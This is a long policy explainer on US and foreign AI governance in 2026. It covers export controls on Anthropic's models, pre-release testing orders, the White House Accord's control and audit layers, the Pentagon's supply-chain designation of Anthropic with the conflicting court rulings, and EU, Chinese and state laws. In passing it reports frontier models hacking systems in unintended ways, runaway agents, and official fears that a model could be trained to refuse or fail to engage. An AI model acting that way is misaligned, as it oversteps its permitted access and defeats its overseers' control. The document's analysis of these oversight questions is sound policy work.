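The order does explain the length of the suspension. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the 18 days of controls from 12 to 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer that could check might keep serving Americans under the next order. Such an order would then be easier for the government to issue, and only foreign customers would lose access.

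### Emergency powers and purchasing

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of other work. It also lets the government demand information about industry. President Biden used this second power in his 2023 order on AI, which required developers training models above a very high threshold of computing power to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. NOTUS reported that technology groups threatened to challenge the order. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

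Biden's order required companies to report to the government but not to wait for a response. The Defense Production Act's power over contracts could do more, for instance by putting a military order for computing time ahead of a commercial one. That power is meant to get the government more of something, so it is poorly suited to stopping a release. It is also much less clear that the Act could force a developer to retrain a model without its usual restrictions, because that would mean making a different product. The Act's main powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

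The government can influence developers through its purchasing, even when there is no emergency. The president can tell agencies what to look for in a supplier, within the limits of procurement law. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling national-security agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A developer can decline to sell on these terms, but TechTarget suggests that the government's voluntary testing of models may become an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. Refusing the tests becomes harder as a developer sells more to agencies and their contractors.

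### Testing before release

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump was due to sign a broader order on testing on 21 May, but cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the order Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30.

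The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to design a classified test of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals, banks or utilities can repair their systems before attackers get the same capabilities.

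The companies agreed to a detailed framework at the White House in August, but the administration didn't plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Smaller American companies with open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

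The strictest reported provision requires the developer to keep a model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access while the government reviews it. If this works as described, it would briefly restrict internal use, which most proposals for government oversight do not cover.

Testing can find a flaw in time to fix it, and it gives defenders a head start. But developers don't have to submit a model for testing or wait past the thirtieth day. Under the June order, the test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger was helping people make biological weapons might never qualify. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the order a step in the right direction. But he told CGTN (2026) that the government must also be able "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security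 risk".

In a sense, the executive branch can already require developers to get a licence. The June order says that its section on testing does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this limits only what officials may do under that section. A later clause preserves every power that other laws give the departments, including Commerce's power to require export licences, which it used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", which describes the events of June fairly well, though not the text of the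 order.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed to a limited release of GPT-5.6 that month, but said he did not like the government picking the customers. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, so cooperating with testing does not guarantee that a developer can keep its model on sale. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants these models overseen by a civilian agency whose decisions people can see and question.

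### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony from companies and sue them over unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Such an investigation can reveal information that a company would never volunteer, such as what its engineers knew about a problem and when. But it can't halt a release by itself. The FTC would have to win a case or persuade the company to settle, which usually takes far longer than a model stays at the frontier.

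### The White House Accord

The day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

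The one-page document makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and asks those that train and deploy frontier models for four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers in full. The original text set no dates, but the signatories agreed on some at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported.

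| What the Accord asks of each company | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it doesn't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
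| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems | "Aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |
| Meetings with the other companies to agree on standards and best practices | No date reported |

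The Accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. It ends with each company promising to carry out the controls and audits whether or not anyone requires them.

The first layer is demanding if taken literally. A company that must "ensure" its models do not hack other systems fails as soon as one does, and several signatories had disclosed such incidents in the preceding months. The third layer is weaker than it looks, because an external auditor (an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims and controls) only has to check whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends to stop a runaway agent within three hours and does so, the auditor can give it a good report, even if three hours is far too long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also names no auditor or testing method. Under the December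 dates, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. The auditor could help write those standards, but it would then be checking its own work.

Anthropic is probably closest to having the third layer, because it admitted METR staff in October. Other signatories may have more to do by the end of the year.

### Executive Order 14434 and the Super Intelligence Force

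On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It imposes no duty on private companies and contains no penalties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition of the term. The law firm thinks this provision could matter later. If Congress adopted the new definition, existing laws that use the old one could cover more products or fewer.

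On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

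The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the Accord's deadlines. It will cover risks to finance, energy, transport, food and water, as well as civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The Force's charter reportedly also includes the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The answer could be the most useful part of the report, because officials now often learn of such incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them.

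None of the reported provisions lets the Force order a company to do anything. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the Force will look for ways to respond to incidents with powers the government already has. Its influence comes from its members, who between them can open an investigation, change what the military buys and speak to the president. Ferguson now helps plan the government's cooperation with an industry that his agency is investigating.

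### The argument over self-regulation

The administration bases its case mainly on competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said in October. Vance has argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Justice Department has intervened in a lawsuit against one state's AI law.

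This position is stronger than its critics usually allow. Developers know the most about their models and can put new controls in place within weeks, while Congress might take a year to write safety tests that the next generation of models would make obsolete. The Accord's four layers also copy an arrangement with a good record. Large companies have long relied on internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a committee of the board to keep their accounts honest. Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve handle risk.

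But these comparisons also count against the administration. The layers work in finance partly because people outside the company can punish a failure in any of them. The SEC can take a company to court, and the Federal Reserve can restrict what a bank does. After fraud at the energy company Enron got past its auditor and board, Congress tightened the law on company audits in 2002 and set up a public body to inspect the auditors.

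Two weeks before the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing its race with China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). If he is right, the administration has greatly overstated the main drawback of binding rules. Events in June partly support him. A private letter took two leading models off the market overnight, and it is hard to see how a published rule with a clear threshold would have hurt American competitiveness more. Anthropic had itself asked for a statute allowing unsafe releases to be blocked through a "transparent, fair, clear" process. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts criticized the Accord, calling self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

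### What happens to a signatory that does nothing?

The Accord contains no penalty for any of the six companies that forms no team, hires no auditor and misses both deadlines. When reporters asked Trump whether the agreement was binding in any way, he answered, "I think it's morally binding." When another reporter asked who should be held accountable if an AI agent commits a crime, he replied that the technology was now called SI, according to Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026).

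Other laws might still apply. Arnold & Porter warns that regulators or private parties could treat a broken commitment as a deceptive practice, and that the SEC could act if a public company's failure made its statements to investors materially misleading. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are all publicly traded. But these laws deal with deception. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor would face serious legal risk, while one that announced in January that it had changed its mind would be much harder to sue. A lawsuit over the promise to "aim" for a board meeting would have an even weaker basis.

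A company could meet every milestone agreed in December while doing very little. It could announce a vague process, adopt undemanding standards and name a small internal team. It could then hire a compliant auditor, keep the audit narrow and send the report to a board committee that meets once. The Accord gives outsiders no right to read the report.

The government could respond by writing the Accord's terms into federal contracts, which would give it a remedy against any supplier that ignored them. It could also pressure the company informally. Commerce has the clearest means to do this with Anthropic, because the letter of 30 June lets it revisit the export controls if the company breaks its commitments. It would have to start from scratch with the other signatories, and a judge might question whether a missing board committee is relevant to export controls. A signatory's exposure therefore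 depends less on the Accord than on how much the president objects to a breach and whether the company is willing to fight him in court.

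## What did the courts decide when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order in June and negotiated an end to it. Three months earlier, it had sued in two courts when the Pentagon moved to exclude it from military work. The judges had to decide what a government customer may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, and they reached opposite results under two different statutes. Neither court decided what the military could do with Claude, the question that started the dispute.

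### From a contract to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It was already using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

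In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

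The dispute worsened after the Pentagon learned that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told officials that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and its contractors' work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national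 security and essential to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to Anthropic.

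Several agencies stopped using Claude within hours. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. He relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had led the negotiations, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

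### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that military decisions should remain under democratic control. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts limit what he may order. A supplier that adds its own limits gives its executives power over military decisions without making them answerable to voters. If one supplier may do this, others may too, and commanders would have to keep track of each company's rules. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, an officer under attack might have to wait for a company's permission to respond.

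Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human supervision. It based this on its own tests, and the company that trained a model is well placed to judge its reliability. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. Anthropic also relied on a seller's freedom to decide what it sells and on what terms, and on the freedom of anyone, including a government supplier, to criticise the government. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

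The Pentagon's argument is a very good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude. It is a much weaker reason to stop others from buying it, because civilian control of the military doesn't depend on which model the federal housing regulator uses. Subcontractors are a harder case, because the Pentagon may depend on Claude without choosing it when another company has built the model into a product. Cancelling Anthropic's own contract doesn't remove that dependence, which is the sort of problem supply-chain laws are meant to solve.

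### The two statutes

Hegseth used two such laws, and the different results depended heavily on a few words in each.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
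| What it protects | National-security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Congress passed the older law because it feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military equipment. Both laws require an agency to find that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth also declared an "urgent national security interest" under the 2018 law, which allowed him to act before hearing from Anthropic.

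### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored the situation as it was before 27 February while the case continued. It covered the two social-media posts and the designation under section 3252. She expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay.

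On 27 August Lin ruled without a trial because she found that the important facts were not in dispute. Anthropic won four of its five claims.

The first concerned free speech and depended on the government's motive. Lin asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, and whether the government would have taken them anyway. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as one reason the risk had grown. Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without any public criticism. Lin didn't believe this. The restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain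 risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence against Lin's view. He threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the clause, which suggests that quietly accepting it would have ended the dispute. Lin answered that the government's lawyers now said they feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract provided, so by their own account accepting the clause would not have removed the risk. Her answer exposes a weakness in the lawyers' position, but it is little evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February if Amodei had accepted the clause.

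The second claim was that Anthropic had no fair chance to respond. The government must normally tell a company the case against it and hear its answer before labelling it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for contracts. Anthropic learned the Pentagon's reasons only after it sued. Lin thought an earlier hearing would have mattered, because the main accusation was wrong. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But a deployed model doesn't change, Anthropic can't access it on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. During the case, the government dropped this accusation and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future model.

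Anthropic also won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. The designation under section 3252 failed because a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. Lin found procedural faults too. The Pentagon's own regulations call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael produced this one while he was negotiating the contract, and he finished it one working day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the statute requires them to.

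The fourth successful claim was that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority. Lin found that nine agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Pentagon itself, had unlawfully ordered an end to the use of Claude. The claim failed against five more, including NASA, because they had taken steps toward ending its use but had not made a final decision.

Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. It had cited procurement laws only in passing, and a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. The loss made little difference to Anthropic, because Lin could still stop the agencies from carrying out Trump's instruction.

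### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

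The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The main question was what "manipulate" means. Anthropic argued that the word should be read in light of nearby words in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires bad intent. Katsas disagreed, holding that a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model's design and operation in the plain sense of the word, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On his reading, the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's reasons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to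 doubt" that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions".

This is a reasonable reading of the words, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list and "any person" is clearly broader than "an adversary". But it covers far too much. A company that sells drones to the government might program them not to fly near airports. That would deliberately restrict how the product works, so the company would meet the definition as fully as one that hid a remote off-switch in the same drones. The agency would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary, but if judges defer to it on that too, the statute hardly restrains the agency.

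Katsas also found enough evidence that Claude was a risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports two of his grounds. Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and the dispute over the operation abroad had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as expected. He wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the Pentagon reasonably worried that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

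Lin had looked at much of the same history and seen little to worry about. Government lawyers repeatedly raised one set of refusals in her court, involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Lin also found that the two disputed limits in the Pentagon's terms were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov. Katsas was more concerned with what Anthropic might train into the next version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

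The Pentagon can test an update before installing it, but tests might miss a hidden tendency to refuse that appears only in a situation nobody tried. This argument applies to every developer, and in Lin's court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, and the two courts disagreed about whether that was a good enough reason.

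The courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The majority held that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic fairly because it promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and let it contest the decision afterwards. Lin had required notice beforehand unless there was real urgency. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. It's hard to see much urgency in Anthropic's case, since the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. Even if the government needed that time to replace a tool its forces depended on, it could probably have heard Anthropic first.

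On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI policy. This contradicts Lin's finding about motive, but the courts were partly judging different measures. The refusal could explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but it can't explain Trump's order to civilian agencies or the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Lin's account fits those measures better, while Katsas's is at least plausible for the narrower measure he had to rule on.

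Henderson thought her colleagues had read the statute too broadly. At the hearing in May, she had already criticized Hegseth's decision, calling it "spectacular". She wrote that Congress passed the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, a future contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

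Michael said on X that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments.

### What is still in force

One designation was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon, so the government had to win in only one court. The other measures mattered more to the rest of Anthropic's business.

| Measure | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's instruction to all agencies to stop using Anthropic | Lin has barred most of the agencies that Anthropic sued from carrying it out |
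| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful, as the government conceded |
| Designation under section 3252 | Set aside by Lin |
| Designation under section 4713 | In force for Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| The Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier | Never in dispute |

An aircraft manufacturer can therefore use Claude to plan airliner production, but not for work on a Pentagon contract. Separating the two kinds of work may be difficult when programmers use the same tools for both. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology and to be careful about what they certify. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a computer industry association that had supported Anthropic in court,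 calls the decision troubling because it leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

The measures Lin blocked could have done far more damage to Anthropic. More than a hundred alarmed corporate customers had contacted the company, which told her court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The blocked measures would also have hindered the government itself. In April, officials from several agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

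Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy AI from another company. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free" to select its AI vendor, and her final relief let the government end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. In April, the D.C. Circuit objected to judges managing "how, and through whom" the military obtains AI. The government has long had broad freedom to choose its suppliers, much as a private buyer does, but it can't drop one for an unconstitutional reason. When Lin's court asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business, and the courts disagreed only about what else the government could do to the company after talks failed.

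### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which would allow all the court's active judges to replace a three-judge panel's decision. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

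Three cases don't prove much, and appeals courts turn down most requests of this kind. Anthropic's request is stronger than most because it can cite a dissent and a conflicting judgment from California, and because the definition at issue could cover almost any technology supplier. The designation remains in force in the meantime. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, may also have to consider the dispute.

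### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were already on GenAI.mil, and in January he had announced that xAI's Grok would join them. His order of 9 January made "any lawful use" the standard clause for all these suppliers. The Pentagon was asking each supplier, whatever its public principles, to accept the law as the only limit on how the military could use its models.

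OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic lost its place. The deal lacked the limits Anthropic had wanted, though the two parties had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for OpenAI's models. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but OpenAI was a rival that had just taken over his customer. A safety layer could be useful if it stops a model from doing things it does badly. But if the contract allows every lawful use, a supplier that blocks one by technical means would seem to face the same objection the Pentagon made to Anthropic, and after the D.C. Circuit's decision it would risk the same designation.

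A group of employees from Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Their employers kept working with the Pentagon, so Anthropic's refusal changed which models the military used but probably not what it could do with them. The Pentagon would have had much more reason to compromise if several leading developers had insisted on the same two limits.

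### How much the courts could block

The Pentagon began removing Claude in March and said in September that it had stopped using all Anthropic products. The 180 days allowed for the removal ran out on 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have come after the military had replaced Claude, and no judge would have ordered it to switch back. The refusal in April to suspend the designation therefore largely decided whether the military would keep using Claude.

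Lin moved faster, issuing her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the first posts. That was early enough to protect its business with civilian agencies and with companies that also work for the military. In an emergency, a court can issue a short restraining order within a day or two. But the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June lasted only 18 days, so even if a suit had been filed on the first day, an injunction at Lin's pace would have come just one day before the suspension ended.

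What courts decide also depends on who can bring a case. Anthropic could show large losses and pay for two lawsuits at once. An American who feared that the military might use AI to watch her would usually have to show that the surveillance had harmed her or was about to. This is very hard to prove when the surveillance is secret. No such person was a party to these cases. Neither ruling settles the two questions over which the negotiations broke down: whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance, and how reliable a model must be before it can kill without human supervision.

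The rulings differed mainly because the judges deferred to the Pentagon to different degrees. Judges generally know less than officials about military risks and don't answer to voters, so they have good reasons to be cautious about overruling them. Lin accepted this in principle, but she checked the Pentagon's stated reasons against the evidence and found that they often didn't match. The D.C. Circuit's majority was much more willing to accept a prediction about what Anthropic might do. If other courts follow the majority, an agency that wants to exclude a developer will rely on section 4713 and declare the matter urgent. Congress could prevent this by limiting the statute to covert or malicious acts. Unless it does, a developer that wants to keep limits on its models will have to consider, before it signs a contract, whether it can afford to lose the business of the government and its contractors.

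## What do laws require of developers, and who enforces them?

Anthropic's lawsuits concerned what a government may do to a supplier, but other laws bind developers whether or not they sell to a government. Some of these laws let someone outside the company stop a release, while others only let officials demand documents and fine the company afterwards. China's rules are the strictest by this measure, followed by the European Union's, and the American state laws, which cover most of the leading developers, are the weakest.

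| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any company offering such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for the most advanced, also risk assessment and incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes, but only case by case |
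| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same companies | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 1 January 2027 | No |
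| China, interim measures on generative AI | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing before launch, for services that could influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service | 15 August 2023 | Yes, before launch |

In China, a company needs permission in practice, although the procedure is officially called a filing. The company first tests its own model against a national standard. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. The company then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests, and waits for the service to appear on an official list.

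This is a real barrier, but the tests deal mainly with what a chatbot tells the public, including on politics. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company doesn't have to file a dangerous model that it keeps inside its laboratory.

### What Brussels can do to a model

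The AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they trained it. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The law presumes that a model is in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so the Commission should learn about the model before customers do.

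The AI Office usually starts with talks and can then demand documents. If the answers are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* extends this power to source code and allows the Commission to appoint outside experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

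The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine for refusing a request. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would exceed €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Few companies would keep selling a model if it meant paying that much.

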